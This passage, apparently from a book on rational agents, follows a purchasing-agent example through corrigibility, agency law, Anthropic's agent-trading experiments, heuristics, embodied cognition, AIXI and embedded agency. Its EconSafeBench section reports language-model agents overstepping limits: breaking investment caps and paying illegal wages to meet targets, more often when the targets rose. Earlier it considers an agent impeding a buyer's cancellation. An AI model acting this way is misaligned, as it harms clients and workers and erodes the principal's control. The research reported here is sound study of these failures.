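The supplier example shows why uncertainty makes an agent more willing to accept correction. Suppose the agent has provisionally ordered from B, and the buyer may cancel and switch to A. If the agent is certain that the buyer is risk-neutral, it expects any cancellation to reduce the order's value from 70 to 60, so it has a reason to make cancelling difficult. If it considers the two kinds of buyer equally likely, the buyer's right to cancel raises the order's expected value from 55 to 65. Russell uses similar reasoning to argue that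 a machine uncertain about its objective would let people switch it off.

This argument requires the agent to learn from good evidence. Naudé quotes Turchin and Denkenberger's warning that an AI that learned human values from popular television might learn them from *Game of Thrones*. A purchasing agent could make a similar mistake. If the firm bought from A for years because B was always sold out, an agent that learned from those orders might conclude that the firm was cautious.

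The agent may also misinterpret the buyer's answer. If it is right nine times out of ten, asking is worth 3.5 instead of 5. If it is right two thirds of the time or less, asking is worth nothing, because the agent should order from A regardless of the answer.

### Duties to the principal

The law has dealt with delegated decisions for much longer than computer science has. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the textbook definition of a rational agent with the definition of agency in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. The textbook definition requires a performance measure, but the measure need not belong to anyone. In the legal definition, a principal agrees that an agent may act on the principal's behalf and affect the principal's legal relations, "subject to the principal's right of control".

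Desai and Riedl argue that computer science's idea of an agent lacks the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest. This gap matters because a purchasing agent usually involves a third party. Naudé notes that AI adds the company that provides the system to the familiar relationship between principal and agent. Suppose B pays the provider a commission on every order, and the provider builds the commission into the agent's performance measure. The agent could then send cautious buyers to B and still be instrumentally rational. A human buyer who secretly took such a commission would breach a duty to their employer.

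The principal may also be held responsible for the agent's mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, whose customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline did not want to offer. The airline was liable for what the chatbot said.

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look for engineering solutions. They do not want courts simply to treat software as a human employee, since penalties and incentives that work on people may have little effect on a program. One engineering solution uses the supplier's application programming interface (API), the set of requests that its software will accept from an agent. The API can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas no matter how the agent arrived at it. Desai and Riedl also propose adding loyalty to the values that developers train into models, and having agents explain themselves early enough for users to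 prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

### Agents that trade for people

The right to control an agent is of little use to a principal who cannot tell when the agent has done badly. Anthropic has run two relevant experiments, both with its own employees.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. A Claude agent then traded books on each person's behalf with the other participants' agents. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and they agreed with their agents on which of any two books was better 61 per cent of the time.

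Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, compared with about 22 or 23 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than a friend might know. The researchers found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, which is a weakness in what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call judgement.

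The 61 per cent figure does not apply directly to the supplier problem, because ranking books is a different task. But if the purchasing agent's guess about its buyer were right only 61 per cent of the time, the conversation would not be worth having, because the agent would still order from A at any accuracy up to two thirds.

The researchers then reran each book market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. Anthropic's earlier experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), gives some idea of how large such an effect can be. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. Nobody could step in once trading began. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

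Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel. In two of the four versions, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

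The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Haiku agents 4.06 and deals by Opus agents 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Tossing a coin for each person would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

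Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. People who told their agents to bargain hard sold items for about $6 more, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for this. With 69 volunteers from one company, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, a firm would be unwise to judge a purchasing agent by its own satisfaction. It could learn more by copying Anthropic's design and giving some of the same orders to two different agents.

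### Targets that conflict with rules

Agents can also fail their principals by pursuing a target too single-mindedly. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests for this with EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent manages investments, sets wages or prices, or does similar work. In each case, the agent should respect a constraint, such as a minimum wage, a duty to disclose fees or a ban on using a client's private data. The pressure to break it comes from the user's direct request, from another person in the scenario, or only from the agent's own performance target.

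All eight models broke some of the constraints. GLM-5 broke them in 8.5 per cent of its actions and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, in 40.6 per cent. Violations were most common when the target pushed directly against a limit, such as when an agent had to reduce labour costs without paying less than the minimum wage. None of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

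In some cases, the agents had a cap on how much of a portfolio they could put into one asset. No model exceeded the cap when the user explicitly asked it to, but when the agents had only a target for returns, two models exceeded it in more than 90 per cent of their trades and two others in more than 30 per cent. A likely reason is that developers train models to refuse improper requests, and the agents with only a target received no such request.

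Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with memory of earlier periods. They raised the target every ten periods and compared these agents with identical ones whose target never changed. In the investment task, every model kept to the cap for the first ten periods. Then the target rose above what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5 per cent. The agents with a fixed target never broke the cap. GLM-5, the safest model overall, went from no violations to 90 per cent and then to 100, so a firm that had watched it for only the first ten periods would have had no warning.

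In the wage-setting task, the final target of 2,200 yuan was below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid illegal wages in at least some of the last ten periods, while GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did. But GPT-5.4 had broken the investment cap in each of the last twenty periods of the other task, so compliance in one task did not reliably predict compliance in the other.

An agent whose utility function contained only the target would be right, by that standard, to break the rule. One remedy is to include the harm in the calculation, as Naudé does by having the agent choose the option L that maximises E[U(L) − C(L)], where C(L) is the harm to other people. This makes violations less attractive, but a large enough return can still outweigh any finite harm. If a firm wants the cap to hold whatever the return, it has to make the forbidden trades unavailable to the agent, for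 example by using a trading system that rejects them. It should also let the agent report that a target is impossible without this counting as failure.

### How calculation changes a firm

Organisation theorists have a more basic objection to this approach. *Making Choices Rational* argues that models of decisions as calculations help to create the decision-making they describe. Managers and software designers who think of a decision as listing options, working out their consequences and comparing them build firms and tools that decide that way. The article traces the view of decisions as calculations through Simon, who helped to found both AI and the study of decisions in organisations. Simon doubted that people could calculate perfectly, but the article contends that he still took rational calculation as the ideal.

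Firms often decide in other ways. James March described a "logic of appropriateness", in which people ask what someone in their position should do in that kind of situation. A buyer might stay with A because the firm does not abandon a partner of thirty years, without estimating what the loyalty is worth. In the "garbage can" model, which March developed with Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen, problems, solutions and people come together almost by accident when there is a choice to make. Sometimes no single person makes the decision. Robert Burgelman found that Intel's strategy had changed through its internal rules and processes long before its managers formally decided to change it.

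A purchasing agent that works from a table of profits and probabilities leaves out such considerations unless someone puts a number on them. The buyer's sense of obligation to A might disappear from the firm's decisions without anyone deciding to remove it. *Making Choices Rational* also cites a concern that firms using systems trained on the same pooled data could become more alike. It draws on theories of organisation, management literature and advertising for AI tools, which are better evidence of how people talk about decisions than of how adopting an agent changes them. A stronger test would follow similar firms before and after they delegated their purchasing.

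The main reply is that a firm cannot delegate safely without a standard it can check. When an experienced buyer explains why an order felt wrong, colleagues who know the buyer can decide how far to trust the explanation, but a firm that places thousands of orders through software needs something that someone else can verify. Ling and colleagues could check most of their constraints automatically by comparing a number in the agent's action with a limit. For some questions of wording, such as whether an agent had played down a risk, they used another language model as the judge. That model agreed with human reviewers on 89 per cent of sampled decisions overall, but on only 77 per cent of those about understatement.

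This reply justifies checkable standards, but they need not take the form of expected utility. A cap on investments is easy to check, and a good agent obeys it because doing so is appropriate for an investment manager, without calculating whether breaking it would be profitable. The firm could protect its old partner, A, in the same way by telling the agent to give A at least half of its orders each year. The firm would then have to decide how much profit it was willing to lose by following the rule, a decision that the buyer who stayed loyal never had to make.

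## Rationality as a fit between an agent and its surroundings

A firm that stays with an old supplier out of loyalty may also be choosing well. If suppliers that delivered last year usually deliver this year, staying with them is an accurate rule that takes little effort to apply. In a market where reliability changes from month to month, the same rule may do no better than picking at random. Some researchers conclude that nobody can call such a rule rational or irrational without knowing where the agent will use it. Others go further and argue that an agent's body and surroundings are part of its decision process.

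A situated agent is one whose behaviour depends on continual interaction with a particular environment. An embodied agent is a situated agent whose body does some of the perceiving, choosing and acting.

### Simon's forager and the scissors

Herbert Simon's paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) considered how simple an animal's way of choosing could be if its surroundings made the task easier. Simon imagined an animal that needs only food, which lies at scattered points on a bare surface. It wanders at random until it sees food and then goes straight there. Let p be the proportion of points that have food, d the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves ahead that the animal can see, and H the number of moves it can make before it starves. Each move brings about d^v new points into view, so the chance that it starves before its next meal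 is roughly

(1 − p)^(d^v × (H − v)).

Suppose that one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and an animal can see 3 moves ahead and make 103 moves before it starves. Its chance of starving is about 1 in 22,000. If food were ten times rarer, that chance would be about 37 per cent. Seeing two moves ahead instead of three would raise the risk almost as much. The animal satisfices and never compares utilities, and whether this is good enough depends on the food supply and how far it can see.

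Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades, the structure of the task and the computing ability of whoever faces it, cut only together. His best-known illustration is an ant crossing a beach. In *The Psychology of Thinking* he sketches the ant's winding path and shows it, unlabelled, to a friend, who might take it for the track of an expert skier. The path is complicated because the beach is, so an observer who ignored the beach would credit the ant with far too much planning.

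Simon nevertheless did not favor embodied theories. He thought of the mind as a system that manipulates abstract symbols, so *Embodying Bounded Rationality* (Petracca, 2021) uses his work as the zero point on a scale of how large a role theories of rationality give the body.

### When a simple rule beats a fuller calculation

The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, developed Herbert Simon's scissors metaphor into a research programme. They call an agent ecologically rational if it makes good decisions with methods that exploit the structure of its environment. Most of the methods they study are heuristics, simple procedures that ignore some of the available information. Each heuristic has rules for searching, stopping the search and deciding.

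One of them, take-the-best, is a rule for guessing which of two options is better on some measure. The agent checks clues in order of how often each has been right, stops at the first clue that favours one option, and chooses that option. Suppose the purchasing agent has to guess which of two new suppliers, C and D, is more likely to deliver on time. In its experience, a quality certificate is the best clue, followed by distance and then age. Only C has a certificate, while D is nearer and older. The agent chooses C without looking at the other clues.

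A fuller method would look up past cases with the same conflict between clues and follow the majority. If the certified supplier is really the better one in 60 per cent of such cases, take-the-best is right 60 per cent of the time. With only three past cases to go on, the fuller method has a 65 per cent chance of finding a majority for the certified supplier and a 35 per cent chance of finding the opposite. It is therefore right in

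0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 ≈ 0.53

of cases. More data would bring it closer to 60 per cent but never above. In a different market, where the certified supplier is better in only 40 per cent of these cases, take-the-best falls to 40 per cent and the fuller method still scores 53.

Take-the-best therefore wins here if the best clue outweighs the others put together and the agent has little data. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) connects such results with the statistical trade-off between bias and variance. A rule that ignores information may be systematically wrong (bias), while a rule that uses everything may react to accidents in a small sample (variance). *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews cases in which using less information and computation made judgements more accurate, contrary to the common assumption that heuristics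 sacrifice accuracy to save effort.

The comparison with a three-case majority favors the heuristic. A good statistician might begin by expecting the certificate to win and change that view only after many contrary cases. This method would do about as well as take-the-best in the first market and eventually better in the second. But the statistician's initial advantage would come from a correct assumption about the market, so how well the method works would still depend on its fit with the environment.

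Todd and Gigerenzer also use this idea to reinterpret some apparent human errors. In many quizzes, people are overconfident in their answers. This overconfidence disappeared when experimenters drew the questions at random from a real environment instead of selecting them, and a later review of more than a hundred studies supported the finding. A clue that usually works will fail on questions chosen because they are tricky. On this view, psychologists who compared the answers only with the laws of probability had examined the mind but not its environment.

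### Robots that used the world as a model

In the mid-1980s some roboticists began to design robots to make use of their surroundings. Robots at the time typically built an internal map, planned a route on it and followed it. Rodney Brooks of MIT instead built robots with layers of control that connected sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might turn the robot away from obstacles, another make it wander, and a third send it towards distant places. Higher layers could override lower ones, but the robot would still avoid walls if the higher layers failed. The robot didn't need to remember where a wall was because it could sense the wall again.

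One of these robots, named Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between its fingers, so the arm only had to put the fingers on either side of a can. No central program had to work out that the arm had found a can and signal the hand to grasp it. This also meant that a person could hand Herbert a can.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, applied similar ideas in 1987 to a video game in which a penguin in a maze of ice blocks has to avoid bees and can kill them by kicking blocks at them. A planning program would need to track hundreds of objects and predict where the bees will go. Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, kept no map and made no plans. It identified things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick", and had rules connecting these to actions. If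 a different bee started chasing it, the same rule applied. Pengi was not a strong player, but it could run from bees and manoeuvre behind blocks to attack them.

Kelemen (1998), in *A View of Rationality at the End of the Modern Age*, gives the simpler example of a mechanical toy ladybird that never falls off the table. Its construction is enough to turn it back at the edge, though an observer might suppose that it represents the edge and reasons about the danger. Kelemen calls this "low-level rationality" because the toy keeps it true that it is on the table, even though its own movement keeps threatening to make that false.

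Simon and Allen Newell hypothesised that a system needs to manipulate symbols to be capable of general intelligent action. Brooks intended his robots as counterexamples. Simon and a colleague, Alonso Vera, replied in 1993 that the robots still computed. Petracca agrees, but points out that these computations were not the centralised kind that Simon's theory described. The robots showed that a machine can act sensibly in an ordinary office without a map. They were weaker evidence about general intelligence, since collecting cans requires very little of it.

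### The frame problem

The roboticists' approach also offered a way round the frame problem, which had troubled builders of planning programs since the late 1960s. In its original, technical form, the problem is that programmers who use ordinary logic must state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, because the program can't infer the former from the latter. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the world, that could require nearly 100,000 statements. Logicians solved much of this technical problem by developing systems in which a conclusion stands until new information overturns it.

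Philosophers then took up the broader problem of how an agent can tell what is relevant to its decision. Dennett illustrated it with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

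This supports the situated view because an agent needs a list of relevant options and states before it can apply expected utility theory. It can't produce that list by checking everything for relevance, as the third robot tries to do. Something other than explicit calculation has to limit what the agent considers, and its body and surroundings often do. Herbert's hand responds to one beam, so Herbert never has to work out that the colour of the walls is irrelevant.

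However, Herbert avoided the problem partly because its designers had already decided what was relevant. Its hand would have closed on a lit candle just as it did on a can. A situated agent can therefore safely ignore most of the world only while it stays in the kind of place that its designers or its own learning prepared it for.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and held that a mental process is irrational if it doesn't consider all the relevant evidence available. Müller objects that no agent with limited resources can do this, and doubts that anyone can state Fodor's version of the problem without dubious assumptions about rationality.

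Müller applies the same reasoning to help from the environment, and concludes that it would be irrational for an agent to avoid using biased heuristics, being nudged by its surroundings, or relying on them to do some of its thinking, because avoiding these influences would waste its limited time and memory. Philosophers often treat such influences as defects. For example, a purchasing agent that checked every pair of parts itself, instead of using a catalogue's grouping of compatible parts, would be more independent, but its orders would be late.

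This is a good argument against ignoring the environment, but it does not justify trusting all of it. A supplier might list its most expensive parts first in the catalogue. The agent needs to know which influences usually help, and in an unfamiliar market it may have to pay for some independent checking.

### Four kinds of embodied rationality

Take-the-best could run on any computer, but some heuristics need a body. To catch a high ball, a fielder can look at the ball, start running and adjust speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. The fielder then reaches the ball without calculating its path. Gallagher, Viale and Gallese (2023) write in *Embodied bounded rationality* that several species use versions of this gaze heuristic suited to their own senses and ways of moving.

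Researchers disagree about how much such cases should change the idea of rationality. The wider movement to which they belong goes by the name of 4E cognition, which Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, define as the idea that cognition is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. Petracca arranges the resulting theories of rationality from the most moderate to the most radical:

| View | What it adds | Does it rely on mental representations? | Is successful adaptation the standard? |
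|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied bounded rationality | The mind represents things by reusing systems for sensing, moving and feeling | Yes | Usually |
| Body rationality | Features of the body supply heuristics | Weakly | Yes |
| Extended rationality | Tools and institutions do part of the thinking | Yes, but not always | Yes, but agents also help to make the standards |
| Embodied rationality | Rational behaviour arises from the interaction of agent and environment | No | No |

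Counting in tens illustrates body rationality. People probably count this way because they have ten fingers, and the number system then makes 10, 20, 50 and 100 convenient for quick estimates. The idea of extended rationality comes mainly from the philosopher Andy Clark, who treats a notebook as part of a person's memory if it does the same job as memory in the brain. Clark writes that our brains "make the world smart so that we can be dumb in peace". He gives markets as one example, because a trader can rely on prices without knowing everything that went into them.

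The most radical view explains rationality without mental representations or computations. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher finds a kind of rationality in the hand itself, which takes the right shape for an object before the person has thought about it. He describes a patient who could not recognise objects by sight and called a pictured clarinet a pencil, while his fingers began to move as if playing it. Rolla (2019), in *Reconceiving Rationality*, also tries to separate rationality from reasoning, which is difficult because even very simple heuristics can look like reasoning. For example, an ant measures a possible nest by running around inside it leaving a scent trail, then returning and noting how often it crosses the old trail. Half as many crossings mean roughly twice the area. Some philosophers count this as genuine reasoning, although the ant probably represents nothing.

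In 2021, Petracca thought the two more moderate views had better evidence. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) noted that nobody had yet run a study that could support or refute the radical view, or distinguish it from its rivals. Petracca returned to the four views, under slightly different names, in the talk "Four shades of embodied rationality". The abstract, in PhilEvents' *Philosophy of science of decision making* (2026), emphasises that the choice between them affects how people ought to judge behaviour as well as how they describe it.

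### Solving problems by acting

In *Enactive Problem Solving and Chatbot Architectures*, Viale and Gallagher (2026) object that psychologists studied decisions mostly through gambles, in which the experimenter has already listed the options. In most everyday problems, such as changing a tyre or negotiating with a competitor, people act, see what happens and act again, which Viale and Gallagher call enactive problem solving. People also deliberate, but often during the work and in conversation with others.

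Much of their account concerns affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible for a particular agent. Affordances depend on the place, on the agent's body, skill and mood, and on social rules, which determine what the agent may do. For example, a buyer who can read engineering drawings may see that a cheaper part would fit after a small change, an option that does not exist for a colleague who can't read them.

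Viale and Gallagher apply the idea to chatbots that support psychotherapy. They compare ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned patients' statements into questions, with "belief–desire–intention" designs, which store explicit goals and plans. ELIZA had no goal for the conversation, so any solution had to come from what the patient said. A chatbot with a built-in goal may stick to it too rigidly and lead patients towards a view of themselves that somebody else chose. Viale and Gallagher therefore suggest that ELIZA, though older and simpler, may be more beneficial.

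They acknowledge a serious problem with this suggestion, which is that a chatbot that follows the patient may only reinforce the disorder. They think a human therapist may have to step in. Their evidence for ELIZA's benefits is anecdotal, and they report no trial comparing the two designs. Most chatbots now run on language models, which fit neither description well. Their point about goals still applies to a purchasing agent. If the agent settles on "cheapest part" after one instruction, the buyer may never get the chance to learn from the first few quotations that delivery time matters more.

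### Three claims about surroundings and bodies

People who argue about situated and embodied rationality often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an agent's surroundings and body affect how well it chooses. Simon's forager, the gaze heuristic and Brooks's robots all support this claim, and hardly anyone denies it. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality assumes it.

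Todd and Gigerenzer make a stronger claim, which they attribute to Simon, that the standard of good choice itself depends on the environment. In their view, a strategy is rational or irrational only with respect to a particular environment, and breaking a law of logic or probability does not by itself make it irrational. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used those laws as the standard in their research on human biases, whatever the environment. Russell and Subramanian take a position between these two, because in their theory the best program varies with the environment but the standard is always expected utility. Take-the-best's success does not settle this dispute, because both sides would measure success in the supplier example by the number of correct guesses.

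Gallagher and Rolla hold versions of the most radical claim, which is that bodily interaction is part of what rationality is. If this is true, a purchasing program without a body lacks something essential to rationality, no matter how well it buys. Müller notes that people present embodied cognition variously as a finding about humans, as advice on designing AI, and as an analysis of what cognition has to be. Only the last would support the radical claim. Müller's own argument about help from the environment does not require so strong a claim.

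The radical claim faces two difficulties. First, Gallagher says the hand takes the right posture for the object and for the agent's purpose, which suggests that the standard is still success in achieving a purpose, and that the hand is an unusually good means to it. Second, some of the philosophers who inspired this view, such as Hubert Dreyfus, doubted that anyone could assess rationality from outside the situation. Petracca describes the alternative as a judgement that people reach together from within the situation. That might suit a conversation between patient and therapist, but not a firm that needs checkable standards for the orders it delegates.

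### Can a decision table include the surroundings?

A decision theorist can accept most of the examples above and still defend expected utility, because bodies and environments can go into the model as options, utilities and probabilities. The forager's eyesight determines what it observes, and its hunger limits how long it can search. Moving to get a better view is an action that takes time and effort, and Good's theorem shows why the information is worth having. If a catalogue saves the purchasing agent an hour, the hour counts as a benefit of using it. On this account, take-the-best is a policy that needs little computation and has high expected utility in some environments, which the theory can identify.

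Todd and Gigerenzer reply that such models often assume an unrealistic amount of knowledge. To calculate when to stop looking for a used car, a buyer would have to know what further searching would find and what it would cost. The earlier rule for when to stop collecting quotations has the same weakness. But a choice can be implicitly rational in Doyle's sense, so a theorist can use the model to judge a heuristic even if the agent never uses the model.

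The embodied theorist's better answer is that an agent has to discover its options before anyone can put them in a table. Savage's small worlds leave out this step. Gallagher argues that the range of solutions is often not there to list until the agent engages with the problem. Gallagher and colleagues summarise similar work by Felin and Koenderink, who describe rational agents as "probing organisms" rather than "intuitive statisticians".

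Suppose the firm's buyer visits B and sees that the parts are always ready on time but wait days for a lorry. The firm could collect them itself, for a sure profit of 90. This option was missing from the table, where the best choice for a risk-neutral buyer was B, worth 70. The decision theorist can add a row called "visit B and see". If the visit costs 5 and might reveal an option worth 90, it is worth making when the chance of finding that option is above one quarter.

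This works if the firm has made enough visits to know how often they turn up something useful. In a new trade it would have to guess both the chance and the value of finding something it can't yet describe. Even a correct estimate of the probability wouldn't help a buyer notice the waiting parts, and it would be of no use if the buyer overlooked them. Expected utility theory is therefore at most a partial account of choosing well, because it covers how to evaluate options but not how to find them.

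The example gives less support to the claim that rationality needs a body. A purchasing program could have found the same option by messaging B to ask why its deliveries were late. A defender of this claim might answer that exchanging messages is also a form of interaction, but that would make interaction the requirement rather than a body.

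## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

A purchasing program that asks supplier B why its deliveries are late also gives B information about itself. B may learn to predict the program's orders, and may even be running the same program if both firms bought their software from the same developer. A decision table leaves this out because it treats the agent as outside the world, choosing a row. A real program runs on a computer in the same world as the suppliers, where people can copy it, predict it or change its code. It is an embedded agent, which means an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, whether or not it has a body.

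### AIXI, an ideal agent outside the world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as a combination of sequential decision theory, which finds the best actions when the agent knows the probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies probabilities when it doesn't. Solomonoff's theory considers every program that could be producing the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones.

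AIXI acts in cycles numbered 1 to m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice in one line:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q for which

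U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

Here U is a universal computer that runs the program q with the agent's actions as input, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. AIXI drops every program that conflicts with its history and weights the rest by length. It then plans backwards from the last cycle, averaging over what it might observe and choosing the best action at each step.

For example, suppose only two programs fit what a purchasing AIXI has seen. In one, B delivers the next order on time. In the other, which is two bits longer, B doesn't. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so AIXI assigns a probability of 0.8 to B delivering on time. These weights depend on the choice of U, since a program can be short on one computer and long on another.

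The formula separates the agent from the world in the expression U(q, a₁…aₘ), where q receives actions from outside and returns only observations and rewards. AIXI also keeps choosing actions until cycle m whatever happens, so it has no hypothesis in which cutting the power to a particular server would stop it from choosing. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not think the game is running their mind.

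No computer can run AIXI exactly, which Hutter calls its major drawback. Approximations exist, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence, defined as expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI's uncomputability also matters for embedded agents, because all of AIXI's hypotheses are computable, so none of them can contain AIXI itself.

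*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts embedded agents with AIXI to show what a theory of embedded agents would need. It divides the difficulties into four problems, which concern an agent's choices, its model of the world, its successors and its own parts.

### Choosing when one's own act is a fact about the world

To compare two acts, A and B, an agent has to work out what would happen if it did each one. An embedded agent that knows its own code may also be able to work out which one it will do. If it is certain that it won't do B, the probability of B is zero, and the usual formula for the probability of a profit given B comes to 0/0, which is undefined.

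Demski and Garrabrant describe a strange failure in an agent that wants only money and can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. The agent knows its own code and the rules of the game. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

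The explanation is a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. If a logical system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. Let P be "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose there were a proof of P. The agent would find it, take the 5 and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent can prove this in its own logic, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and it takes the 5.

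An agent could avoid many such errors by occasionally acting at random and learning from the results. But a rare random act may have different consequences from the same act done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's code and might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, but would not hire an agent that planned to steal.

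Demski and Garrabrant argue that people take the 10 without difficulty, but that nobody can yet give a general account of what people are doing when they consider the alternative. The example supports this modest conclusion well. Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that commercial AI systems will fail the way the agent in the example does.

### Two copies of a pricing agent

The problem becomes more practical when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two shops sell the same part and use copies of one pricing agent. Each copy must either hold its price or undercut the other, without seeing what the other does. The table gives the profit of the copy making the choice:

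| | Other copy holds | Other copy undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| This copy holds | 8 | 1 |
| This copy undercuts | 10 | 3 |

Only the sellers' profits appear here. Their customers would be better off if both undercut.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what the act would cause. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's. If q is the probability that the other copy holds, holding is worth 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q, and undercutting is worth 10q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 7q. Undercutting is better by 2 whatever q is, so both copies undercut and each earns 3.

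Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an act by the payoff it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that act. Let p be the probability that the other copy does the same as this one. Holding is then worth 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p, and undercutting is worth 3p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 7p. The agent should hold if p is greater than 9/14, or about 0.64. For exact copies in identical circumstances, p is close to 1, so both hold and each earns 8.

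*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Both copies compute the same function, so either both hold or both undercut. The agent should hold, because it gets 8 if both hold and 3 if both undercut.

The main objection to causal decision theory is that agents who follow it do badly in such cases. They also do badly in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a small prize beside it. The causal agent takes both, and usually finds the box empty. A causal theorist can reply that the agent's act does not affect the contents of the box, or the other copy's price, so leaving the small prize would only lose the agent money.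 Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, object that causal theory treats an act as an intervention from outside the world, although an embedded agent's deliberation is part of that world.

One objection to evidential decision theory is that it can favour an act that indicates a good outcome but does not help cause it. Suppose that undercutting always earns a seller 2 more than holding its price, and that strong demand adds 10 in either case. Sellers tend to hold when they expect strong demand, so demand is strong for 80 per cent of those who hold and 30 per cent of those who undercut. The theory appears to favour holding by 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, although holding does not increase demand and earns the seller 2 less. A defender can answer that an agent that has already seen its own demand forecast learns nothing more about demand from its act,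 but this works only if the agent can observe whatever is influencing its choice. Philosophers usually discuss the objection through the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does better than evidential theory in that case and better than causal theory in Newcomb's problem.

Functional decision theory requires a comparison that nobody has defined. If the pricing function in fact returns "hold", asking what would happen if it returned "undercut" is asking about a mathematical impossibility. The intended answer is clear enough for exact copies, but much less clear for two programs that share half their code. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent's control over other agents decreases as they become less similar to it, but they know of no account of how this would work.

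Part of the dispute disappears when a developer is choosing a program that will determine how both copies behave. Installing a program that holds causes both copies to hold, so even a causal theorist should prefer it if the aim is to maximise the two shops' profits. The theories still disagree about what a copy should do once it is running, but an engineer who judges whole programs, as bounded optimality requires, may not need to settle that.

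Being predictable can matter to an agent even when there is no copy of it. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of Alice, who draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that she has a high card whenever she shows nothing, and she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she loses only 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice should follow the policy she would have chosen before the draw, and not show even a low card. This requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation she might face.

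### Modelling a world larger than oneself

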